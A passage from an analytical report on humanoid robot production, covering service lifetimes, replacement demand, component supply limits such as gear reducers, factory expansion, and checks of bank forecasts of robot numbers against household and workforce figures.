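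Agility Robotics, whose Digit humanoids work in warehouses and factories, assumes a five-year life for the complete robot in the cost model for its next robot (Chaddha and Minevich, 2026, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*). US companies also depreciate robots over five years for tax, so the figure may reflect accounting practice as much as engineering. Digits have worked more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, which is too little to show that a typical Digit will last five years. Six or seven robots working single shifts would reach that total in five years (own calculation).

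Better evidence on robot lifetimes should come soon. Agility listed its shares in November 2026, and Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, expects the company's quarterly reports to include any mechanical problems. The IFR is also starting an annual survey of humanoid suppliers. Until actual retirements are recorded, a five-year lifetime is easier to defend than a ten-year one for humanoids built in the next few years. Ten years is plausible for later models if they become as durable as industrial robots.

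### Converting hours into years

Engineers often measure durability in hours or cycles, while forecasts need years. The conversion depends on how hard the robot works (own calculation):

| Working life | One shift, 2,000 hours a year | Two shifts, 4,000 hours a year | Near-continuous, 8,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 5 years | 2.5 years | 15 months |
| 20,000 hours | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years |
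| 40,000 hours | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |

A robot that works near-continuously for ten years needs to last 80,000 hours. Forecasters who assume both near-continuous work and a ten-year life are therefore assuming robots far more durable than any yet demonstrated.

Agility's model sets the robot's life at five years whether it works one shift or two, so its total working time is either 10,000 or 20,000 hours. Chaddha and Minevich report that the second shift cuts the cost from about $40 an hour to about $20. If the robot wore out after 10,000 hours, it would last two and a half years on two shifts, and most of that saving would disappear.

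Working robots for more hours a year reduces the number makers must build only if the robots would otherwise become obsolete before they wore out. A billion robots working single shifts do 2 trillion hours of work a year, as do 250 million working almost continuously. If each robot wears out after 20,000 hours, either fleet needs 100 million replacements a year. If robots instead become obsolete after five years regardless of use, the larger fleet needs 200 million a year and the smaller one 50 million (own calculation).

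### Keeping a billion robots in use

A constant stock of a billion robots needs the following yearly output (own calculation):

| Average life | New robots a year | Compared with passenger cars made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 333 million | 4.2 times |
| 5 years | 200 million | 2.5 times |
| 10 years | 100 million | 1.3 times |
| 15 years | 67 million | 0.8 times |

If robots last less than about 13 years, keeping a billion of them in use takes more new robots each year than the number of cars the world now makes. Bank of America's 3 billion robots would need three times as many replacements at the same lifetime. If they lasted five years, they would need 600 million replacements a year, nearly half the number of smartphones shipped in 2025 (own calculation).

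### When output has to fall after the peak

An industry can need more factories while its market is filling up than it needs afterwards. Suppose that the number of robots in use follows a logistic curve:

N(t) = K ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

In a logistic forecast, the number of robots in use, N, grows by k × N × (1 − N/K) a year, where K is the ceiling and k is the growth constant. This growth comes from first purchases. It peaks at Kk/4 a year at date t₀, when N reaches half the ceiling, then falls towards zero as the market fills. Replacement demand eventually settles at K/L a year, where L is the average lifetime of a robot in years. Output therefore has to fall after the peak if Kk/4 is greater than K/L, which simplifies to kL > 4.

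Output can overshoot at slightly lower values of kL, because some robots already need replacing when first purchases peak. Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy simulated logistic growth with several survival curves, and their results imply a kL threshold between about 2.9 and 3.7 (own conversion). This means an industry's output overshoots if it installs more than about 60% to 70% of its final stock within one average service life.

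The model has been tested on two industries. World nuclear capacity grew quickly relative to the assumed 50-year life of a power station, giving a kL of about 11.5 (own calculation). At its peak, the industry was connecting new capacity at nearly three times the rate needed for long-run replacement, and connections fell by almost 90% between 1982 and the 2000s. Smartphones spread faster than nuclear power, but their life is so short that kL is only about 1.5, and their sales levelled off without a comparable collapse. The smartphone result is weaker evidence because the service life was chosen to fit the sales.

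Morgan Stanley's forecast can fall on either side of the threshold. On the logistic path with a ceiling of 1.1 billion robots, k is 0.45 and first purchases peak at about 123 million a year (own calculation):

| Service life | kL | Long-run replacement demand | Compared with the peak in first purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.3 | 367 million a year | 3 times as high |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 220 million a year | 1.8 times as high |
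| 10 years | 4.5 | 110 million a year | 11% lower |
| 15 years | 6.7 | 73 million a year | 41% lower |

Production may also swing below and above the long-run level before it settles. With a fixed ten-year lifetime, production on this path recovers from its fall in the late 2040s and climbs above 130 million in 2055, when the robots built at the first peak all retire (own calculation). Actual lifetimes vary, which spreads those retirements over more years. Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy find that a wide enough spread quickly damps the later waves but does little to lower the first peak.

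Kramer and Haigh (2009) argue, in *No quick switch to low-carbon energy*, that the lifetime of an industry's products limits how fast the industry can profitably grow. Energy equipment lasts for decades, so factories big enough to replace all of it in ten years would then sit mostly idle for many years. Investors therefore have reason to stop adding capacity well before reaching that scale.

Robots on a logistic path avoid the simplest form of overshoot only if k stays below 4/L. Going from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.4/k years, so under this limit it must take more than 1.1 times the service life. For robots that last ten years, the minimum is 11 years, slightly longer than the 9.8 years on Morgan Stanley's logistic path. For robots that last five years, it is 5.5 years, so Morgan Stanley's path is already slow enough (own calculation). Kramer and Haigh's argument therefore matters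 much less for humanoids than for power stations, unless humanoids prove durable.

Even then, building for the peak could be profitable if a factory recovered its cost within a few years or could switch to other products. Makers could also bring out new models to encourage earlier replacement. Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy suggest that smartphone makers do this, which keeps their production steadier.

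After a research trip to Shenzhen in 2026, Morgan Stanley told investors that the rapid development of humanoids could cause excessive competition in the near term and excess capacity in the long run, according to CnTechPost. On the bank's own forecast, the overshoot calculated here wouldn't arrive until the late 2040s, but overcapacity could come much sooner if rival makers all build for the same customers. Factories sized for Roland Berger's optimistic 3 million shipments in 2030 would be more than 80% idle if demand that year matched IDC's forecast of about half a million (own calculation).

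## How fast factories and parts suppliers can expand

A forecast can also fail because makers can't build robots fast enough. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate the limits in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They start from past growth rates, then work out the factories, workers and parts that higher output would need. They assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and mostly leave out robots that help build robots.

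### Current output and its growth

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | About 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | About 3.5 years |

The humanoid trend is the fastest and the least reliable. Extending it to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids a year, which Denain and Rivière consider highly speculative. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. In addition, most buyers today want humanoids for research or marketing, so current sales are weak evidence of demand for robots that do useful work. Growth may already be slowing. If makers ship 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint Research projected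 in August, the doubling time is now about seven months (own calculation).

The trend is still some evidence of future growth, because makers have so far put little money into automated production lines and could grow quickly once they do. Quadrupeds are a better guide, since customers already use them for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers charge over 90% less for them than the American company Boston Dynamics does, and their basic models cost about $1,600. Robotic arms are a mature product, but their growth picked up again in the 2010s, when Chinese manufacturers began buying them in large numbers.

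### How much a demand shock speeds things up

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, buyers would want far more of them than makers could supply. To estimate how production would respond, Denain and Rivière look at wars, when governments needed much more of a complex product at short notice. The table gives the factor by which yearly production grew before and after each shock. The last column is our own calculation.

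| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted (FPV) drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
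| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

By one estimate, a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. That range excludes the fastest case, rubber, and the slowest, drones. Rubber makers started from almost nothing and needed four years to build an industry, even with government money. Drone makers needed no large factories at first and went from small workshops to making more than 2 million drones a year.

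Applied to robots, the range gives doubling times of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. For humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that the doubling time lengthens to nine months and that a shock arrives at the end of 2027, when makers are producing at a rate of 200,000 a year. The rate would reach 10 to 30 million a year three years later. The starting rate of 200,000 looks reasonable because Counterpoint's third-quarter count is equivalent to an annual rate of about 64,000, which would reach 200,000 by the end of 2027 if it doubled every ten months (own calculation).

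The upper end is much harder to believe. Going from 200,000 to 30 million in three years requires 5.3-fold growth a year, faster than any case in the table. Reaching 10 million requires 3.7-fold growth a year, which is slower than wartime US tank production (own calculation). A robot that could replace most manual labour might attract more money than any of these products did. But wartime governments could order whole industries to switch to weapons, while robot makers would have to outbid other manufacturers for workers, buildings and parts.

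The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo interprets the aircraft record slightly differently in a comment on the online essay *how quickly could robots scale up*. He estimates that production of combat aircraft grew tenfold in the first one to two years, then roughly doubled each year. If humanoid production followed the same pattern from 200,000 at the end of 2027, it would reach 4 to 8 million a year by the end of 2030 (own calculation).

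### Building and staffing the factories

Output can't rise far above its existing trend until new factories open. Tesla took 8 months from breaking ground in Shanghai to building trial cars. Denain and Rivière expect a robot factory in China to take 6 to 9 months if money is not a constraint, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months, which saves Western makers a lot of time but Chinese makers very little.

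Tesla's factories for its humanoid, Optimus, now provide a check on both Western estimates. Tesla stopped making the Model S and Model X at its factory in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and announced on 21 October that Optimus production had started there. The conversion took under six months, although the line is still far below full speed. Tesla is also building a new Optimus plant in Texas. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that builders had only just cleared the site in late March and had put up most of the main steel frame by September. Two years from the start of construction would be spring 2028.

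To estimate floor space, Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory owned by Agility Robotics. It makes only 150 to 500 humanoids a year but has a target of 10,000. They assume it will reach 60% of that target, which works out at about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year. Car factories make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot, so the assumption isn't outlandish, but RoboFab's actual output is still less than a tenth of the assumed figure. The study's estimates for 10 million humanoids a year scale up as follows (the second column is an own calculation):

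| Requirement | 10 million humanoids a year | 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Factory floor | 110 million sq ft | 1.1 billion sq ft, about 100 km² |
| Plants the size of Tesla's in Texas | 20 | 200 |
| Construction workers | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Factory staff | 40,000 to 120,000 | 400,000 to 1.2 million |

At 0.1 vehicles per square foot, the 96.4 million motor vehicles made in 2025 needed about 960 million square feet. At the same rate, a humanoid industry making 100 million robots a year would need slightly more assembly space than the motor industry has now (own calculation). That is a huge amount of building, but there would be time to spread it over ten years. If 20 plants opened each year and each took a year to build, 40,000 construction workers would be enough.

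Staffing is less certain. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people. At the same number of workers per square foot, making 100 million robots would take nearly 8 million workers, more than six times the top of the range (own calculation). The lower figures hold only if big factories need far fewer people per robot. None of these estimates includes the parts suppliers' buildings and staff.

At 0.09 robots per square foot a year, Tesla's planned million-a-year line at Fremont would need 11 million square feet, and the Texas plant, where Tesla eventually wants to make 10 million robots a year, would need 110 million (own calculation). Tesla must therefore expect to make many more robots than cars in the same space, or its stated capacities are far too high.

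Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* also assumes that car factories could make more robots than cars, but bases this on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If converted car factories could produce half that weight in 80 kg robots, they would make about 840 million a year. The floor-space method gives only about 80 million a year for the same factories (own calculation).

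The lower figure is probably closer, at least at first, because assembly work depends on the number of joints and fasteners as well as on weight. The China head of the German parts maker Schaeffler says assembling one robot joint still takes dozens of bolts, according to Science and Technology Daily's *人形机器人瞄准百万台产量* (2026). Todd's figure also covers only assembly, and car factories don't make the precision gearboxes that robots need.

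### The component test

A factory can't finish a robot if even one part is missing. The most humanoids that makers can build in a year is therefore

ceiling = the smallest value, over all parts i, of Aᵢ ÷ nᵢ

where Aᵢ is the yearly supply of part i available to robot makers and nᵢ is the number of those parts in each robot.

The tightest limit comes from reducers, the gearboxes that let a small motor lift a heavy limb by trading speed for torque, or turning force. Denain and Rivière count three types. Planetary reducers suit joints that carry weight, such as thighs, while cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain-wave reducers, also called harmonic drives, are compact enough for wrists. World production and the number in the study's reference humanoid give these ceilings:

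- Planetary: 3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year.
- Cycloidal: 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000.
- Strain-wave: 12 million ÷ 12 = 1 million (the study gives the supply and the ceiling, from which the count of 12 follows).

The ceiling is the lowest of these, 500,000 a year. That is about 30 times production in 2025 and ten times Counterpoint's projection for 2026. The next table compares the limits from other parts with two Bank of America forecasts, 1.2 million shipments in 2030 and 10 million in 2035. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

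| Part | Ceiling with today's supply | Share of today's supply needed for 1.2 million | Needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 240% | 20 times today's supply |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 240% | 20 times |
| Strain-wave reducers | 1 million | 120% | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 96% | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint position | 1.25 million | 96% | 8 times |
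| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | 80% | 6.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 26% | 2.2 times |

These ceilings are too high in one respect, because they assume that humanoid makers get the entire world supply, when industrial robots and machine tools use reducers too. If the makers of those machines used half the planetary reducers, the ceiling would fall to 250,000 humanoids (own calculation). The ceilings may also be too low, because public production data is patchy and probably misses some output. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, told the US government that estimating demand for robot components is "nearly impossible" without a standard parts list or good supply data.

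The component test measures how much suppliers make now, and by that measure cycloidal reducers have a lower ceiling than harmonic drives. *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, by the consultancy McKinsey, instead assesses how hard it would be to make more. It lists harmonic drives among the most likely bottlenecks, considers roller screws riskier still, and treats cycloidal reducers as easier to scale. A shortage of cycloidal reducers might therefore come before a shortage of harmonic drives and end sooner.

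McKinsey says that making more harmonic drives, a type of reducer, requires dedicated tools, precise measuring equipment and long approval processes. Denain and Rivière are more optimistic, pointing out that reducers need accuracy in micrometres rather than nanometres and don't require clean rooms. They expect reducer output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a demand shock, in line with suppliers' current plans. With a shock, they think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible.

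Parts makers are already responding to demand. Schaeffler says it now stamps a reducer part that the rest of the industry makes by machining, which is much slower. *Humanoid robot demand boosts planetary gear reducers* (Liao, 2026) reports that reducers led growth at the gearbox maker Apex Dynamics in the first half of 2026. The supply of high-precision grinding machines, which are needed to make harmonic reducers and roller screws in volume, may be slower to expand. *Humanoid robots 101* (Bank of America Institute, 2025) notes that a few European and Japanese companies still dominate the market for these machines.

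### How the design changes the result

The number of parts in each robot matters as much as the supply of parts. Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 more in its latest hands, according to McKinsey, whereas Denain and Rivière put the number at roughly 50 in each hand. If every hand actuator needed its own strain-wave reducer, 50 extra reducers per robot would cut the number of humanoids that the supply of these reducers allows from 1 million to about 194,000, and 100 extra would cut it to 107,000 (own calculation). Finger reducers are much smaller than those in other joints, so existing suppliers may not be able to switch to making them.

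Suppliers also have to make spare parts. If makers build F robots a year and owners keep S in use, suppliers have to make F × n + S × r of a part each year, where n is the number in each new robot and r is the number of replacements each robot in use needs per year. A fleet of 500,000 robots, each with 50 reducers in its hands that are all replaced once a year, would use 25 million replacement reducers annually. That is twice today's output of strain-wave reducers, not counting those needed for new robots (own calculation).

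Simpler designs raise the limit that parts supply sets on humanoid production. Bank of America Institute says that a hand with six independent movements can do 60% to 70% of what a human hand can, and warehouses or light factories may not need even that. Some makers could use only rotary actuators, so the supply of roller screws would not limit their production. Others could use cheaper ball screws, which would raise the limit from 1.5 million humanoids to 2.5 million.

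Building a mixture of designs would also let makers produce more robots from the same supply of reducers. The bank's typical humanoid uses 16 strain-wave (harmonic) reducers and no planetary or cycloidal ones. After makers had built 500,000 of Denain and Rivière's reference robots, 6 million strain-wave reducers would be left over, enough for another 375,000 robots of the bank's design. The world's present supply of reducers could therefore go into 875,000 humanoids, not 500,000, if there were enough of every other part (own calculation). The bank's design also has 14 linear actuators with roller screws, so the supply of those screws could limit production instead.

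Morgan Stanley expects full-size models to rise from 30% of China's humanoid market in 2026 to 70% in 2028 (Chen, 2026, *China's robot rush*). Larger robots need stronger joints, so counting reducers alone could understate how much harder it will be for suppliers to meet demand.

### Magnets, batteries and chips

Powerful, compact motors depend on magnets made with the rare-earth metal neodymium. McKinsey reports that China accounts for about 69% of rare-earth mining and 90% of magnet processing and refining. It also notes that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has blamed magnet supply for problems in Optimus production. But Bank of America Institute expected in April 2025 that magnets would not be a bottleneck in the near term. Musk and the Institute can both be right if the problem is getting an export licence rather than making enough magnets. A licence dispute would hurt Tesla far more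 than Chinese companies such as AgiBot and Unitree, and Chinese companies now make nearly all humanoids.

Robot makers outside China can't easily replace their Chinese suppliers. *The Robot Beat* (2026), an industry newsletter, reports that even Korean companies such as LG and Hyundai are years from making harmonic reducers and rare-earth magnets in volume. A ban on Chinese parts could therefore keep Western production well below the world ceiling.

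Battery makers produce about 2 billion kWh a year. If each robot carried a 2 kWh pack, 100 million new humanoids would take 10% of that. Replacement packs for a billion humanoids, working single shifts and changing batteries every one to two years, would take 1 to 2 billion kWh a year, between half and all of present output (own calculation). A fleet that size would be decades away, and battery production is growing for other reasons, but a test based only on new robots would miss this demand. Shortages can also occur further along the supply chain. Tesla reported in mid-2026 that a shortage of finished battery packs was the main limit on its car production.

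The risk with onboard chips is again access. American companies dominate the market for processors used in humanoids, and Bank of America Institute warns that Chinese makers could struggle to scale up if they lost their supply. McKinsey doesn't expect a general shortage. It considers the lack of a standard, safety-certified control computer a bigger problem, because each maker has to combine separate products from several suppliers.

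### What could be possible by 2030

Denain and Rivière use factory delays and reducer supply to estimate how fast makers could be producing humanoids at the end of 2030, three years after a demand shock. In their estimate, makers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of full-speed growth. The last two columns of the table are this report's calculations.

| Humanoids a year at the end of 2030 | The study's judgement | Yearly growth from 200,000 | Reducer supply needed |
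|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | 2.0× to 2.5× | 3 to 6 times today's |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on time | 2.9× to 3.7× | 10 to 20 times |
| Above 15 million | Only if things go unusually well, probably with simple hands | Over 4.2× | Over 30 times |

The first range is cautious. If production kept doubling every nine months after 2027, with no shock, it would reach 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030 (own calculation).

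Bank of America's forecast of 1.2 million humanoid shipments in 2030 fits within these limits, but only if parts supply grows. Those robots would need 7.2 million planetary reducers, and suppliers now make 3 million. If output quadruples to 12 million by 2030 and other industries keep using 3 million, the remaining 9 million would be enough for 1.5 million humanoids (own calculation). Alongside the forecast, Bank of America Institute lists reducers, actuators, sensors and batteries among the parts that suppliers don't yet make in the volume or at the cost required.

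Roland Berger's optimistic figure of 3 million humanoids in 2030 is harder to reach because it would take 18 million planetary reducers, 50% more than a fourfold increase in supply would provide. IDC's forecast of just over 510,000 needs hardly any expansion if robots get the whole supply, so its low forecast must reflect weaker demand or slower technical progress rather than a shortage of parts.

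### Announced and delivered capacity in 2026

In October 2025 Tesla planned to have a production line for a million Optimus robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later most of that line was in place, but Musk said it would take at least another year to reach full speed, about 20,000 robots a week, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). Tesla gave investors no figure for current output.

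The best available estimate is from The Information, a technology news site, as summarised in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla went from making a few dozen robots a week in the second quarter to several hundred in August, and managers hoped to have a line capable of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year. If "several hundred" means 300 to 500, Tesla was making robots at about 2% of the line's planned capacity (own calculation). Most of the robots stayed inside the company for testing, training and data collection, and they aren't the version Tesla intends to sell.

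Going from 1,000 robots a week at the end of 2026 to 20,000 a week a year later would be a twentyfold increase, more than four times faster than the growth in wartime rubber production. A single production line can grow faster than a whole industry because its equipment is already installed and only has to run properly. But Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and Musk expects the weakest part of the supply chain to limit how fast production grows, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). The component test checks for this limit. Suppliers have already had trouble maintaining quality at higher volumes.

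Tesla also has to develop many of the parts itself. "With Optimus, there is no supply chain," Musk told investors on a call transcribed by AllMind. He expects the robot to be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled up. In December 2026 he was still promising a useful Optimus at scale in the last quarter of 2027, but he didn't say how many (Hale, 2026, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*).

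Figure says in *BotQ*, a description of its factory, that its suppliers could support 100,000 robots or 3 million actuators within four years. That is 30 actuators per robot, the same number as in Bank of America's typical design. Omdia's count for 2025 implies that Figure shipped fewer than 3,000 robots that year, or under 3% of the 100,000 (own calculation).

Chinese makers have delivered more. AgiBot's total output doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in the three months to late March 2026, according to *The Robot Beat*, and reached 20,000 by September. That is about 1,700 robots a month during the first doubling and 1,700 to 1,900 during the second, so monthly output hardly grew over the summer (own calculation). Milestone announcements are too rough to prove a slowdown, but a shortage of reducers is unlikely to have caused one, because the whole industry uses about a tenth of what the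 component test allows.

Weak demand is more likely to limit expansion. *China's humanoid robot race* (Li, 2026) concludes that Chinese mass production has run ahead of proven demand. Even so, plans for more capacity can push forecasts up. When Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's 2026 shipments in June, it cited the growing number of companies planning mass production by the end of the year, including the carmaker Xpeng. A forecast based partly on announced capacity isn't evidence that the extra robots will sell.

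### Growth slows as output rises

Output can fall well below capacity even for an established product such as Tesla's cars. The capacities listed for each model in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026) add up to at least 2.5 million vehicles a year. Tesla built 464,391 in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 1.86 million, or at most 74% of capacity (own calculation).

Production of those cars has almost stopped growing. Tesla built 1.85 million vehicles in 2023, 35% more than in 2022. In the second quarter of 2026 it built 451,758 (Tesla, 2026), about the same rate as in 2023, and its third-quarter output was only 4% higher than a year earlier.

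Smartphone shipments grew for longer and then levelled off. Makers shipped about 300 million in 2010, 1 billion in 2013 and nearly 1.5 billion in 2016. Growth averaged about 50% a year in the first three years and 14% in the next three, and shipments in 2025 were lower than in 2016. In the older motor vehicle industry, production rose from about 58 million in 2000 to 96 million in 2025, or 2% a year (own calculations).

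The five types of robot follow roughly the same pattern. Yearly output of humanoids and quadrupeds is in the thousands and doubles in less than a year, while output of drones and wheeled robots is in the tens of millions and takes about three years to double. In most of these mature markets, a lack of customers probably slowed growth more than a lack of factories. Smartphone production, for example, levelled off at 1.5 billion a year for reasons other than a shortage of parts.

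### How long a supply ceiling lasts

The current ceiling of 500,000 humanoids reflects the capacity suppliers chose to build for current customers. According to McKinsey, low orders give suppliers no reason to invest, while high prices keep orders low. Once orders are large and predictable, suppliers can add production lines within a few years. A forecast is feasible only if they can add those lines as fast as it requires.

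The next table starts from 500,000 in 2026 and assumes that reducer supply quadruples by 2030. After that, supply keeps doubling every two years in one column and doubles every three years in the other, which is roughly the current pace for drones and wheeled robots. Both columns assume that the whole supply goes to humanoids and that the reference design stays the same (own calculation).

| Year | Ceiling, doubling every two years | Ceiling, doubling every three years after 2030 | Roland Berger, baseline | Bank of America |
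|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 million | 2 million | 1 million | 1.2 million |
| 2035 | 11 million | 6 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 2040 | 64 million | 20 million | 30 million | About 115 million, implied by its stock forecast |
| 2050 | 2 billion | 200 million | 100 million | |

By 2050, the supply of reducers would no longer limit most of the forecasts. Even with the slower growth, suppliers could easily support UBS's 86 million humanoids a year or Roland Berger's 100 million. Of the paths worked out earlier, only Morgan Stanley's forecast with constant growth, which requires about 265 million robots in 2050, would exceed that supply.

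Reducer supply constrains forecasts for the 2030s much more. Both forecasts of 10 million shipments in 2035 fit within reducer supply if it doubles every two years, but not if it doubles every three. Bank of America's forecast of 300 million robots in use by 2040 exceeds what either pace would allow. At the faster pace, makers using every available reducer could build about 180 million humanoids from 2036 to 2040, while the bank's figures require 271 million. To meet that forecast, reducer makers would have to expand much sooner, as Denain and Rivière think they could after a demand shock. For example, if there were enough reducers for 5 million humanoids a year by 2030, doubling supply every two years would provide enough for 160 million a year by 2040 (own calculation).

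## How many robots could be wanted, and at what price

If parts supply no longer limits production by 2050, the number of robots in use will depend on how many people want them and can pay. A forecaster therefore needs a ceiling, the installed base at which demand is satisfied and net growth stops. Nobody can measure this ceiling for a product that has barely reached the market, so forecasters estimate it from the number of homes, workers or hours of work.

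### Three formulas for the ceiling

For household robots, the ceiling K is the number of households, H, multiplied by the number of robots expected in each, u:

K = H × u

For workplaces, a forecaster can start from the number of workers, W, the share of them that robots replace, q, and the number of workers each robot replaces, r:

K = W × q ÷ r

Counting hours of work makes the assumptions behind r visible. If each person works h hours a year, robots take over a share q of those hours, each robot runs for R hours a year, and v is its output per hour compared with a person's, then

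K = W × h × q ÷ (R × v)

The two workplace formulas give the same answer when r = R × v ÷ h. To replace 2.5 people who each work 2,000 hours a year, a robot working at human speed has to run 5,000 hours a year (own calculation).

### Rebuilding Bank of America's 3 billion

In its forecast of 3 billion humanoids in 2060, Bank of America Institute assumes that robots replace 20% of industrial workers and 50% of service workers, with each robot replacing 2.5 workers in industry and 1.5 in services. It also assumes an average of 0.7 robots per household in the "steady stage", so the bank treats 2060 as the year the market is full.

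To check the total, we need the number of people, households and workers in 2060. The UN's main projection has world population passing 10 billion by 2061, according to Population Matters' *Reproductive Rights and the UN’s 2024 Population Projections*. Household numbers are less certain because no organisation collects them consistently. The UN Statistical Commission's *Harmonizing the estimation of total number of households* (2025) describes a crude substitute, dividing population by average household size. World Data Lab's *Size the buying unit, not only the population* gives 2.14 billion households in 2026, about 3.9 people in each, and projects that households and population will grow at the same rate until 2036. If household size stays the same until 2060, there will be about 2.6 billion households that year (own calculation).

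About 186 million people are unemployed in 2026, or 4.9% of the labour force, according to Daily Sabah's *Global unemployment to hold steady, but decent jobs lacking*, which reports figures from the UN's labour agency. That leaves about 3.6 billion in work. Farming employed 26.1% of the world's workers in 2023, according to the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. The table assumes that the same share of people work in 2060 as now, that farming falls to 10% of jobs, and that a third of the other jobs are in industry (own calculation):

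| Use | Workers or households in 2060 | Robots | Share of robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 1.3 billion workers | 104 million | 4% |
| Services | 2.6 billion workers | 870 million | 31% |
| Households | 2.6 billion households | 1.82 billion | 65% |
| Total | | 2.8 billion | |

The rebuilt total is within 7% of the bank's. If average household size fell to 3.5, households would own 2 billion robots and the total would be almost exactly 3 billion. If farming kept its present share of jobs, the total would be 2.6 billion.

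The rebuilt shares also suggest that the bank's 2025 text, which gives services 65% of the robots, households 32% and industry 3%, probably swaps the labels for services and households. At 1.5 workers per robot, 65% of 3 billion robots would replace half the service workforce only if that workforce numbered 5.85 billion, far more people than are likely to be working in all sectors combined. The household share would imply only 1.37 billion households, when there are already 2.14 billion (own calculation). Swapping the two labels removes both problems. Bank of America Institute's 2026 text also supports the swap, as it gives households 62%.

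The bank's arithmetic is correct, but its inputs are judgements. It assumes that robots will do the work of about 1.6 billion people, more than a third of everyone with a job in 2060. Halving the share of service workers replaced would remove about 435 million robots from the ceiling, and halving the number per household would remove 910 million. The industrial assumptions have little effect on the total because industry accounts for only 4% of it (own calculation).

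Population forecasts could also be wrong. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague at Northwestern University expect world population to peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to a Chinese news report (红星新闻, *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年*, 2026). A population a tenth smaller would lower the rebuilt ceiling to about 2.5 billion (own calculation). The household part might fall by less, because households are getting smaller in many countries with shrinking populations. World Data Lab expects China to lose 45 million people by 2036 but gain 39 million households.

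Long-range household projections have missed by more than that. *Global Projections of Household Numbers Using Age Determined Ratios*, by Jennings, Lloyd-Smith and Ironmonger, projected growth from 1.56 billion households in 2000 to about 2.66 billion in 2030. World Data Lab's figures point to about 2.2 billion in 2030, so the projection looks about 20% too high. An error of that size would change Bank of America's household ceiling by nearly 400 million robots (own calculation).

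### Morgan Stanley's household figures

Morgan Stanley expects 10% of US households (15 million robots) and 3% of Chinese households (about 4 million) to own a humanoid by 2050. It assumes one robot per household, so these figures imply 150 million households in the United States but only 133 million in China (own calculation).

The American figure is reasonable. Global Issues' *The Rise of One-Person Households* (2017) put the number of Americans living alone at 35 million, or 28% of households, which implies 125 million households. In China, 66 million registered one-person households made up 15% of the total, which implies about 440 million households, more than three times the number implied by Morgan Stanley's figures. Putting a robot in 3% of those households would take 13 million robots, and 4 million robots would reach only 0.9% of them (own calculation). Morgan Stanley may have applied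 its 3% to a narrower group, such as households above a certain income, but its summary gives the figure for households in general.

The error changes the forecast very little, since another 9 million robots would add less than 1% to Morgan Stanley's global total of 1 billion. The gap between that total and Bank of America's 3 billion comes mostly from how many robots each bank expects households to buy. Morgan Stanley forecasts 80 million household robots in 2050, or about one for every 31 households, while Bank of America expects seven for every ten households in 2060. Their workplace forecasts are close, at 930 million robots for Morgan Stanley in 2050 and about 1.1 billion for Bank of America in 2060 (own calculation).

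### Counting tasks and hours

Citi's *Embodied Intelligence* (2025) estimates an upper limit for industrial robots by counting tasks instead of people. If robots take over 30% of manufacturing tasks within ten years, the number in use would rise from about 4 million to almost 30 million, growing by more than 20% a year. The International Federation of Robotics predicts little more than a third of that growth rate.

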